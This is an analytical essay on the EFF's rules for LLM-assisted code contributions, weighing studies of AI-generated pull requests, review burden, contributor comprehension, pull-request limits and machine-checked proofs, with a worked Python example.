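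The number of lines is only a rough guide to how long a review takes. Ten lines of encryption code might take a day. If a 6,000-line change only renames one function wherever it appears, a reviewer can run the same renaming and compare the results in minutes.

A small change that nobody needs presents the opposite problem. For example, a contributor might reword an error message that no user has complained about. The new wording is correct and a reviewer can read it in a minute, but the project gains almost nothing, and fifty such changes would take an afternoon to review. EFF listed the two problems separately in its announcement, where it worried about code that is "only marginally useful or potentially unreviewable". Developers at the Public Knowledge Project (PKP), which makes software for academic journals, use the term "extractive" for both. They apply it to any contribution that takes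 more effort to review and integrate than it is worth to the project, whether or not the contributor used AI.

The hardest case is a plausible change with a hidden fault. Say a contributor adds 15 lines that make Certbot retry every minute when a renewal fails. The tests pass because the second attempt succeeds in them. But if Let's Encrypt has an outage, every copy of the program will retry once a minute, and the extra traffic could prolong the outage. The patch looks easy to review, but to find the fault, a reviewer has to think about how thousands of copies behave together, and nothing in the changed lines suggests doing that. A rule about reviewability helps little here because a project lead can only invoke it when the difficulty is visible.

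### Why effort stopped being a signal

Reviewers were scarce before LLMs. The maintainers of Godot, a free game engine, wrote in June 2026 that they had long had too few reviewers but had "successfully ignored" the problem. Then pull requests became easier to make and more arrived, while each one still took as much work to review and the number of people able to review them stayed the same.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, describe this as a tragedy of the commons, in which people use up a shared resource because each gains from using it and bears little of the resulting loss. Here the shared resource is reviewers' time. A contributor who submits a generated patch may get a bug fixed or a more active-looking GitHub profile, while the maintainers do most of the checking.

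Now that contributions take little effort to write, maintainers have also lost a useful sign of commitment. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a free engine for running database queries. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) explains that opening a pull request used to take substantial effort, which showed commitment to the project, and maintainers responded with a careful review. Someone who had spent a week learning the code probably needed the change and would probably stay to correct it. A person who has spent two minutes on a prompt can now submit something that looks the same. Linebender's developers add that reviewers feel pressed to give such a person the benefit of the doubt, and so provide more feedback than the contributor's effort deserves.

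In a hypothetical example, a small project receives three times as many changes once contributors use LLMs, and a smaller share of them are good enough to accept.

| Invented figures | Before LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per month | 20 | 60 |
| Minutes to write each change | 300 | 15 |
| Minutes to review each change | 45 | 45 |
| Share good enough to accept | 60% | 25% |
| Contributors' total writing time | 100 hours | 15 hours |
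| Review time needed | 15 hours | 45 hours |
| Acceptable changes submitted | 12 | 15 |
| Review time per acceptable change | 75 minutes | 180 minutes |

Contributors now offer the project 15 good changes a month instead of 12. But suppose its maintainers have 20 hours a month for review, which used to be enough for everything. Now they can review about 27 of the 60 changes, and if they take them in order of arrival, they will find only about 7 worth accepting. The project gets fewer good changes than it did before LLMs, and its backlog grows by about 33 changes a month.

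The result depends on the assumptions. If the share of good changes had stayed at 60%, the maintainers would accept 16 a month and be better off, even with a growing backlog. So whether LLM contributions harm a project depends largely on their quality and on how quickly reviewers can recognise the bad ones.

### What maintainers have recorded

The largest collection of bad contributions comes from Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". One of the three read the 1,959 matches and removed 173 false positives, which left 1,786. Maintainers had flagged nearly all of these.

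The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, and was still 335 in July, the last month covered. Of the pull requests, 1,748 were closed without being merged, half of them within about six hours. Maintainers closed about 90% of these, and bots or the submitters closed the rest. Only 11 pull requests, or 0.6%, were merged. Raskin and colleagues contrast this with a merge rate of about 85% in a study from before AI coding tools, but the comparison is weak evidence about AI contributions in general, because maintainers had already labelled these submissions as slop and were unlikely to merge many.

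Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any such pull requests, and two of them, the machine learning library Transformers and the Python tool Click, accounted for 42% of the total. The true number of affected projects is certainly higher, because many maintainers close bad submissions without using the word "slop". The rise over time may also be partly due to the word's growing popularity.

The flagged pull requests were mostly small. Half changed no more than 37 lines, and the typical one touched two files, the same as in the earlier study. EFF's limit of 400 lines would therefore not have affected most of them. Maintainers cited size as a reason in only 37 cases. They more often said that the changes made no sense (122), had no value (92), duplicated another open pull request (76) or did not solve the underlying problem (64). Two thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an issue, so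 the usual trouble was a poor or redundant response to a reported problem.

Raskin and colleagues cite earlier work by Afroz and others for evidence on pull requests that weren't selected for being bad. In 2025, the 294 repositories in that work received more pull requests and merged a smaller share of them, and one-time contributors fared worse relative to everyone else.

Lamb's figures show the pressure on one project, DataFusion. It had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request there more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Automated tests, which had rarely waited more than a minute or two for a machine, sometimes took over seven hours to start, until the maintainers arranged for them to run on contributors' own GitHub allowances.

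Lamb infers that most new submissions came from short prompts with little human checking, but he gives no count. A backlog also grows when reviewers slow down, and he admits that he starts too many things at once. The tripling of first-time authors is better evidence because it doesn't depend on review speed.

Lamb also shows that reviewers can, with effort, make a change reviewable. One pull request had more than 1,200 lines of code and tests, and its effect was hard to verify. After several rounds of revision, the maintainers merged a 191-line version that made the change clear. This was a good result for DataFusion, but the reviewer had to ask for clarity that the contributor should have provided.

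Developers' discussions suggest why this work is so tiring. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts collected in September 2025. An LLM assigned themes to the posts, and one researcher checked every label and changed 234. One poster described a team of six reviewers who received 30 pull requests a day. Another felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". In response, some teams limited pull requests to 500 lines, close to EFF's figure, while others had contributors explain their code in a live walkthrough.

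The researchers found the posts by searching for the exact phrase "ai slop" and dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully, so the collection is a record of complaints. It helps explain what bothers reviewers, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot show how many reviewers are bothered.

### A company where output doubled

The best evidence that teams can absorb far more code comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, with colleagues whose AI use had not changed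 as a control.

Output per active developer rose from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. Part of the rise was a company-wide trend, and the study's main estimate of AI's own effect is a 46% increase. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, so if generated code were usually as bad as the slop in Transformers and Click, someone should have noticed.

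The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company kept up mainly by having people review a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

A stable reversal rate is reassuring about sudden breakages, but it doesn't capture faults that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to change later. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out these problems. They also consider the company a favourable case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories. Certbot and Privacy Badger were both created before 2022, and the gain in the company's repositories from before that year was small and not statistically significant.

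The more important difference is that a company pays both the people who write code and the people who review it, so an hour saved on writing can make up for an hour lost on review. In an open source project, a stranger saves the hour and a maintainer loses it. A company also decides what its developers work on and can make them fix their mistakes later. Maintainers can't do either with outsiders, and one of Lamb's main complaints is about patches for problems that nobody has.

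Many open source projects don't pay their reviewers. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, a post on EFF's blog, Quintin (2026) notes that a few volunteers maintain critical systems such as the programming language PHP in their free time. EFF falls between the company and these projects, since its own staff review outside contributions. It could let AI tools approve more of the code, as the company does, but people install EFF's software to avoid surveillance, and a missed fault could expose them to it.

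### Whether LLM code hides repeated bugs

EFF complained that LLMs produce buggy code that looks human-written, and added that the bugs "can be replicated at scale". The obvious test is to have people and LLMs write the same functions and compare the results.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in Python, Java and C. They took human-written functions from open source projects and gave each function's description to an AI model, which wrote its own version. The models were from OpenAI's GPT family, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers then ran static analysers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

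The generated functions were about half as long as the human ones, had about half as many branches, and had a recognisable style when the researchers compared them in bulk. This is some evidence against the claim that LLM code looks human, but a reviewer still might not be able to identify a single generated function. Even trained detectors do poorly on code alone.

The evidence for repeated faults is stronger. Problems in the generated code tended to be simple and repetitive, such as inputs that a function accepts but never uses. If thousands of contributors rely on the same few models, the same mistake can appear in many projects. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security warnings than human code, and more severe ones, but in C the human code had more of the serious warnings.

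Some of these warnings will be harmless. The comparison is also slightly unfair to both sides. The models had only a short description of each function, without the rest of the project, while the human versions came from established code that may have collected special cases over the years. The Python results matter most for EFF, because Certbot is a Python program and EFF's other projects mainly use languages outside the study.

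The models' age is a bigger limitation. Contributors in late 2026 have much better models than DeepSeek-Coder or Qwen2.5-Coder, so the error rates in the main comparison are out of date. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The analysers reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. But the researchers had picked those tasks because they tended to produce problems, so the figures don't describe ordinary work. Anthropic has also since released Opus 5.5. The test shows that the same kinds of fault still occurred in a newer model, but not how common they are in the pull requests EFF receives now.

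One maintainer's experience suggests that badly flawed AI-generated fixes have become less common. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, recalls that the early generated fixes he saw were fundamentally wrong and covered up deeper bugs. Over the past year, they improved to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". He is grateful for the AI contributions because people who used to send bug reports now send detailed patches.

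This impression comes from one project, without counts, and Lamb's is much gloomier. In December he still saw a lot of generated code that was "correct" but solved the wrong problem or treated only a symptom. At DataFusion, several contributors had submitted separate patches for similar database queries, and each patch led to new bugs that produced wrong answers. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began work on a general design. This resembles what EFF meant by bugs at scale, although Lamb notes that people made all these kinds of mistakes before LLMs.

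De Icaza and Lamb disagree less than they seem to. De Icaza assumes that every pull request comes from a user with a real problem, and Lamb wants to review users' work first. But DataFusion also receives patches from accounts that submit to more than 20 projects in a month, and the owners of those accounts may never have run DataFusion. Better models improve the quality of a fix, but that helps less when nobody wanted the fix.

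De Icaza also disputes that review is still time-consuming. Before he reads a patch, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and he says they catch design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. In the invented example, a tool that cut each review from 45 minutes to 20 would let the maintainers get through all 60 changes in their 20 hours. Lamb, however, finds that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly because an agent approved them, and that the code gets worse as a result. AI review probably saves time for someone who knows the code as well as de Icaza does and still reads it. For EFF, it would reduce the time spent checking code but would not help a newcomer gain experience.

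### A project lead's judgement

The February clause let a lead quickly decline a confusing submission that did not seem worth the effort to understand, without having to prove that an LLM wrote it or find the bug. It was also flexible enough for a lead to accept the 6,000-line renaming and decline a dense 200-line patch, whereas a fixed limit on length would do the reverse.

How much this helps depends on how accurate the lead's first impressions are. The project in the earlier example receives 60 changes a month, 15 of them acceptable, and has 20 hours for review. A five-minute look at each change takes 5 hours and leaves time for 20 full reviews. If the lead picks those 20 well, they could include all 15 good changes, twice what the project would accept by taking submissions in order. If the lead's first impressions are no better than chance, the 20 will include only 5 good changes, fewer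 than the project would accept without the quick look.

Nobody has measured how accurate maintainers' first impressions are. Some of the reasons that Raskin and colleagues recorded were easy to verify, such as code that failed to build. But in 117 cases the maintainer said only that the work looked AI-generated, and in 82 the reason was the contributor's profile, for example a new account that had opened several pull requests quickly. In 439 cases, a quarter of the total, the maintainer gave no reason. (The researchers say in their summary that this was true of "most", which their own count does not support.) Three quarters of the unexplained cases came from Transformers and Click. The researchers suspect fatigue, though they also mention that projects may have a policy of not replying.

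Only 4% of authors protested. Perhaps the rest agreed, or had put in so little work that they didn't care. A sincere beginner might also leave without protesting.

Quick judgements can hurt beginners most, because they have no record to offset a bad first impression. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, gives priority to users of the software, people who have contributed before, work that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old. He used to put newcomers first, but now believes this is unfair to established contributors, who were waiting weeks for his replies. He concedes that the new order creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" for anyone without a track record, but trusts that motivated people will find a way. Godot's maintainers offer newcomers a more definite route. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests can start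 with bug fixes and documentation, but needs permission before proposing a new feature or a major reorganisation.

Lamb thinks open source has become much less valuable for learning programming because AI tools teach it faster than tired maintainers can. EFF seems to disagree, since its current page describes review as a way for people to gain experience. Refusing a contribution without explaining why defeats that purpose.

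EFF's four grounds are fairer to newcomers than the old clause because contributors can check most of them before submitting, for example by counting lines or reading a checklist. They may find it harder to tell whether a change fits "the team's projected work plan", since the coding page doesn't say where to find the plan. Some of the worst cases, such as the 15-line patch that retries every minute, could still pass all four. EFF's leads will still need some discretion, and they could make it less arbitrary by telling the contributor in a sentence why they declined the work.

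### Limits on open pull requests

Maintainers can also restrict the number of submissions without judging any of them. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting that limits how many pull requests a person can have open at once if they don't have write access (permission to change the project's files directly). Someone who reaches the limit must close a pull request or wait for a maintainer to merge one before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, they have also been able to set one limit for all of an organisation's repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026), so EFF could choose a single number for every project under its account.

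The nearest equivalent in EFF's policy to GitHub's pull request limit is the ground about "multiple pull requests submitted in a short cycle", which gives no number and relies on a maintainer noticing the pattern. GitHub's limit applies automatically and equally to every outsider without an exemption, so nobody is disadvantaged because their account is new or their prose sounds like a chatbot's. It also makes contributors decide which of their changes matter most. DataFusion's maintainers set their limit at three, and Lamb says the choices people make help him see what they care about.

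Some maintainers are enthusiastic about pull request limits. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a developer of the AI agent AutoGPT says the limit has "helped us want to review pull requests again". The article offers testimonials but no before-and-after figures for any project. At DataFusion, the number of open pull requests was still rising in December, although it might have risen faster without the limit.

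Limits on how many pull requests each person can open may not help much, judging by Raskin and colleagues' data. Most of the 1,074 authors in their collection had only one flagged pull request. Click's 291 came from 256 people, so a limit of three per person would have stopped very few of them. Such a limit works against the occasional account that opens a dozen in an afternoon, but not against hundreds of people who each send one. It also doesn't affect someone who submits one patch to each of several hundred projects, a gap that GitHub says it is exploring ways to close.

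In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that such limits address the volume of submissions but not the problem of trust. Chiang's examples are the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through software packages. In both cases, the malicious releases came from already trusted developer accounts. An exemption from the limit should therefore only let a contributor submit more work, and maintainers should review that work as carefully as anyone else's.

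## Understanding code that a model wrote

EFF also expects contributors to check their code before a maintainer sees it. Its February wording was "thoroughly understood, reviewed, and tested", and a contributor can do any one of these without the other two.

To understand code is to know how it works and why it is there. To review it is to read the whole change critically, looking for mistakes and for anything that doesn't belong. To test it is to run it and compare the result with what should have happened. Suppose a contributor asks an LLM for a function that names the backup copy of a website certificate, so that "example.org.pem" becomes "example.org.bak":

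```
def backup_name(filename):
    return filename.rstrip(".pem") + ".bak"
```

The function has a bug. In Python, `rstrip(".pem")` removes every dot, p, e and m from the right until it reaches some other character, instead of removing only the ending ".pem". "example.org.pem" is handled correctly because the removal stops at the g, but "example.com.pem" also loses the m of "com" and becomes "example.co.bak". If the same server holds a certificate for example.co, one backup will overwrite the other.

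A contributor who only tests the function might run it on "example.org.pem", get the right answer and submit it unread. One who only reviews it might read both lines carefully and wrongly assume that `rstrip` removes an ending. Someone else might know about this mistake, tell the LLM to use `removesuffix` instead, and be able to explain how that works. But if they don't read the rest of the change, they could miss that the LLM has altered an unrelated settings file. If they don't run the code, they could miss that the project still supports an old version of Python without `removesuffix`.

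Software Freedom Conservancy tells contributors to spend "substantial time" reviewing LLM-assisted work before they submit it. That helps, but the contributor who misread `rstrip` could review the code for an hour and still misunderstand it.

### Grades of understanding

People can understand the same code to different degrees. With the backup function, a contributor might be able to:

- say what it does: it strips certain characters from the end of a name and adds ".bak";
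- say why it does it this way: the server loads every file ending in ".pem", so a backup needs a different ending;
- predict what a change would break: if the project switched to ".crt" files and someone updated the function to match, example.com would start to work but example.net would lose its t;
- repair it after criticism: replace `rstrip`, add a test for example.com and leave everything else working.

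Maintainers can read the code to see what it does, so they need the contributor's help least with that. The reason for a change is often not in the code, and they may have to get it from the contributor. The contributor's ability to repair the code saves maintainers the most work. EFF's rule that contributors handle later modifications themselves depends on that ability, and the Rayhunter participant was willing to accept a poor first draft if its author could improve it.

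Some projects require less understanding. Brethorst's *Our Policy on AI-Generated Contributions* requires contributors to the Open Transit Software Foundation to be able to say what each part of their code does and how it works. Someone could do this line by line without knowing why the project needs the change.

A reviewer can learn a lot from one question that makes the contributor work through a case, such as "What happens to example.com?" Asking "What does this function do?" is a poor choice because the contributor can answer by paraphrasing the code. Rust's *Writing LLM-created code*, a guide for people who work on the language's compiler, includes the questions "Why does your test trigger the bug?" and "What are you still not certain about?" If the contributor deletes a question without answering it, Rust reviewers may close the pull request.

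### Contributors who relay a chatbot's answers

This kind of questioning fails when the contributor pastes the question into a chatbot and posts the answer. Lamb often receives what look like unedited AI replies to his review comments within minutes. He learns little from them and doubts that the contributors learn more. He writes that he can revise generated code himself, and that doing it through a "meat proxy" only adds work. LLVM's policy and webpack's *AI Usage Policy* include the same sentence, which begins "Passing maintainer feedback to an LLM doesn't help anyone grow".

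The chatbot may well be right, since a good model would probably find the `rstrip` fault as soon as someone mentioned example.com. But the maintainer could have asked a model directly, and still doesn't know whether the contributor would notice a wrong answer. Models do give wrong answers about code, and *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents can struggle to understand it too.

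EFF's rule against generated replies allows contributors to use a model to learn. A contributor could ask one to explain `rstrip`, try the function on example.com, and then reply in their own words, so the reviewer talks to someone who knows the answer.

### What the experiments found

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Oertel, Klünder and Hebig tested people on code they had just produced, which is close to what happens in review. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each wrote one short function by hand and another with an LLM chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in both functions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

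Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with the LLM, and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. The researchers estimated that each fault took about 33, 42 and 87 seconds to find, respectively. Working with the LLM therefore gave people much of the familiarity they would have gained from writing the code themselves.

The loss was also small compared with the time saved. Participants needed about 15 minutes to produce a function with the LLM and 25 without it, then spent only half a minute longer searching the LLM version for faults. Those who copied more of the task description into the chat and kept more of the generated code were slower to find faults. Ten participants, including one who described the process as "tests pass, zap, done", said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

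Memory explained part of the gap. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the LLM code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar difference. Right after a programming session, 22 of 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 14 of 29 who had used it. Forgetting a line isn't a serious failing in a contributor, because they can look it up.

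Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, distinguished several kinds of understanding. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they wrote most of the program themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.8 large.

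| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Agent users were much worse at saying what their code was for but about equally good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The students also had to add features without the agent, the closest task in these experiments to repairing a patch under review, and the groups did not differ significantly. The agent users understood less but started with better code, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

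*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers worked on two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, an effect size of 0.74, with the widest gap on debugging questions, according to the summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

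Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or debug their code, and their average scores were below 40%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or about concepts, and averaged 65% or more. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the stronger or more curious engineers asked better questions. The quiz covered the library, not the participants' own code, so it is more relevant to EFF's hope that newcomers will gain experience than to whether they can explain a particular patch.

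Two further experiments found no significant difference in comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first by hand and then with GitHub Copilot. The students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, but scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without it. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but earned a third of the comprehension marks. After editing the code, the students who understood most went back to look at it nearly five times as often as the rest.

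*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with reading code did not raise scores on a comprehension quiz. Participants reacted 11% more slowly on a side task when they had the assistant, a sign of greater mental effort, although they did not report working harder. Asking a model to explain code therefore does not guarantee that the reader will understand it.

### What short laboratory tasks leave open

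Most of these participants were unlike regular Certbot contributors. Many were students, and they worked on small, new or unfamiliar programs for an hour or two at most. Someone who has worked on Certbot for years knows the code around a generated patch and might understand the patch quickly, but might also trust it too readily. Oertel and colleagues found that people who rated their coding skill higher found faults faster, but people with more years of professional experience were slightly slower, so it is hard to guess whether experience would help or hurt. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied experienced developers, but only ten.

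The tools were also weak by current standards. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues ran a fairly small Qwen model on their own machines. Oertel and colleagues think better models could leave people with less to correct, and so less reason to study the code, but could also write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to follow.

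A bigger problem is that the experiments mostly measured what people picked up without trying. Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their study, and Balepur and colleagues did not tell students that questions would follow. An EFF contributor knows that a reviewer may ask about the code. Shen and Tamkin announced their quiz, and the AI group still did worse, but the researchers had also encouraged everyone to work fast. None of the experiments required people to study generated code until they could explain it, which is what EFF wants. Generating code saved ten minutes of writing in Oertel's experiment, and a contributor who spent that time reading the code might well close the gap in understanding.

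### People submit human code they barely understand

Programmers copied code from websites long before LLMs, often without knowing why it worked. The students in Qiao's experiment answered only about half the questions correctly after working by hand. Oertel's participants missed more than one in ten of the faults in functions they had written minutes earlier. If EFF took "thoroughly" literally, it would have to reject a lot of human work.

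That is a good reason to hold everyone to the same standard, as EFF did in its February sentence, but a weaker reason to excuse generated code. Someone who writes a clumsy patch by hand has at least decided what to try, and can usually explain it to a reviewer. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Who is scientific code for?* that research involving code has long rested on the assumption that at least one person understands why the code exists, and that this no longer holds as scientists use agents more.

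"Thoroughly" is still too strong. Rust's guide is more realistic because it tells contributors that it's fine to be unsure and ask for help. A contributor who writes "I don't know whether this works on Windows" tells the reviewer what to check. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small changes they can fully understand, which would also suit the beginners EFF hopes to teach.

### Changes too large to read line by line

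Lamb mentions the example of an agent that can write 50,000 lines of new code overnight. Nobody is going to understand all of that in a morning. If people have to read every line, they lose much of the benefit of using the agent.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that agents on professional teams produced code faster than developers could understand it, and that teams sometimes knowingly accepted working code before they could explain it or change it safely. Some developers then gave the bugs back to an agent and relied on regression tests, which check that existing features still work. One said that because people couldn't follow the code, the team "let AI inspect it" whenever a bug appeared.

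Programmers don't read all the code they depend on. Certbot's developers can use Python without studying its source code because they know what it is supposed to do, and its maintainers are responsible for the rest. A new, large generated component has no maintainers of its own. A contributor could learn only its purpose, inputs, outputs, and how it can fail, but then EFF's staff would have to learn how it works internally.

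For now EFF mostly avoids the problem, because it gives low priority to anything much over 400 lines. The 50,000 lines would make 125 pull requests of that size. Under this policy, EFF gives up some large features that an agent could build well. A company with its own engineers and a big testing budget might reasonably choose differently.

### Tests and proofs as substitutes

EFF could ask for better evidence about the code, usually tests, instead of asking what contributors know. Tests are more reliable than a contributor's confidence, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. An LLM that misuses `rstrip` may also write the test and choose example.org, an input that the faulty code happens to handle correctly.

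A machine-checked proof is much stronger. The programmer or an LLM writes a mathematical argument that the code has some property, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would "much rather have the AI prove" to him that its code is correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the LLM makes things up in the proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

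Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs cover 239 "fuzz-test entry points", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Fuzz testing feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and an entry point is a small test program that passes those inputs to part of a library. For each one, the proof guarantees that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code). The guarantee holds within a mathematical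 model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

No reviewer could promise that much after reading the code. But the proofs don't show that the libraries give correct answers. The backup function, for example, handles "example.com.pem" without crashing but returns the wrong name, so it could pass a no-crash proof and still destroy somebody's backup. The proofs also don't cover code that the entry points don't reach, or versions compiled for other kinds of processor.

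Other proofs do cover whether results are correct. kirancodes quotes a theorem that if lean-zip, a compression library, compresses and then decompresses any data smaller than a gigabyte, it returns the original. That is an excellent guarantee, but it doesn't cover files compressed by other programs. Somebody has to notice that gap and decide whether it matters.

With a proof, people need to understand the property more than the code, and the property may be far shorter. For the backup function it could be "two different certificates never get the same backup name", and an attempt to prove that would have exposed the fault. If a contributor supplied a proof of a property that the maintainers had read and wanted, EFF would have much less reason to insist that the contributor understand every line. LLVM already lists a proof from Alive2, which checks that a compiler optimisation preserves a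 program's behaviour, as "a strong signal of value and correctness", though it still expects contributors to answer questions. EFF could make a similar allowance but might not use it often. Privacy Badger has to cope with websites that change all the time, so it would be hard to state exactly what "works correctly" means.

### Who looks after the code later

A proof or test suite applies to the code as it is now. Somebody will have to change that code when Let's Encrypt alters its rules or a browser drops a feature, and may have to change the tests and the proved property too. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes "comprehension debt" as the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it must know to maintain it. If neither the contributor nor the reviewer understood a patch when it was merged, the next person to work on it starts with unfamiliar code. In Oertel's experiment, people took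 more than twice as long to find each fault in unfamiliar code as in code they had produced with an LLM.

An agent could make the later change, and often will. But the practitioners' study also found that agents tend to add new logic on top of old code instead of reorganising it, so the code may become harder for the next person to follow. And a project such as Rayhunter can't leave every decision to an agent, because a wrong decision might make the tool report that no cell-site simulator is nearby when there is one.

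Under LLVM's policy, the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". While a pull request is open, maintainers can enforce this by closing it if the contributor doesn't fix its faults. Accountability means much less after the code is merged, because volunteers change jobs or lose interest, and EFF can't make one come back in two years to explain a function. Its staff have to learn what they need during review, while they can still ask the contributor. They especially need to learn the reason for the change, which they are least likely to recover from the code later.

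## What counts as a human-written comment or document

EFF asks for human "comments and documentation" in its announcement and human "commit descriptions and comments" on its coding page. Neither document defines these terms or says how much help a writer may accept from a model.

### Which texts the rule covers

The table shows whether each version clearly includes a given kind of text.

| Text | Announcement | Current coding page |
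|---|---|---|
| Code comment | Yes | Yes |
| Comment used to generate a reference page | Yes | Yes, except perhaps in Python |
| README file | Yes | No |
| Manual | Yes | No |
| Pull request description | No | No |
| Commit message | No | Yes |
| Reply to a reviewer | No | Yes |

"Comment" can mean a note in source code or, on GitHub, a message in a discussion. EFF's announcement pairs the word with documentation, so there it probably means notes in the code. On the coding page it could mean either, but a separate guideline on that page already forbids generated replies to reviewers, so "comments" would add little if it meant only messages. The requirement for human writing therefore almost certainly covers code comments.

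Some notes in the code also end up in the documentation, because a program collects them and builds a reference page from them. In Rust, the language of Rayhunter, these notes are ordinary comments that begin with three slashes. In Python, the language of Certbot, they are "docstrings", pieces of quoted text at the top of a function:

```
def backup_name(filename):
    """Return the file name for the backup copy of a certificate."""
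```

A docstring is not strictly a comment, because Python doesn't ignore it and can display it while the program runs. It is documentation, so the announcement covers it. A contributor who took the coding page literally could still let a model write it, though EFF probably didn't intend that.

The page doesn't mention pull request descriptions, and this omission is probably accidental too. In February it said "descriptions", which could apply to pull requests as well as commits, but the current text says "commit descriptions". A pull request description might count as a comment, since GitHub shows it as the first message in the discussion. EFF surely wants people to write it themselves, because it asks them to write their own issues and replies.

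Neither version mentions the text that a program shows its users, such as error messages and menu labels. Rust's *LLM Usage Policy*, by contrast, sometimes allows contributors to use an LLM for the code around a compiler's error message, but not for the message itself. EFF invites volunteers on its coding page to translate interfaces, but its AI guidelines don't address using an LLM for this. A volunteer could apparently submit an LLM-generated Portuguese translation of Privacy Badger's menus if they disclosed it and met the rule on understanding, which they could hardly do without knowing Portuguese.

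Bevy's rule on "public-facing prose" is clear about manuals and pull request descriptions but not about code comments. Anyone can read the comments in a public project, but they are written for developers.

### Content, sentences and responsibility

Someone who writes a comment unaided chooses what it says, composes the sentences and vouches for the result. With an LLM, a person may do only some of these. Suppose a contributor asks a model for a README file and gets one that covers installation and renewal but omits backups. If the contributor checks the file and submits it, they vouch for it but haven't chosen its content or composed its sentences.

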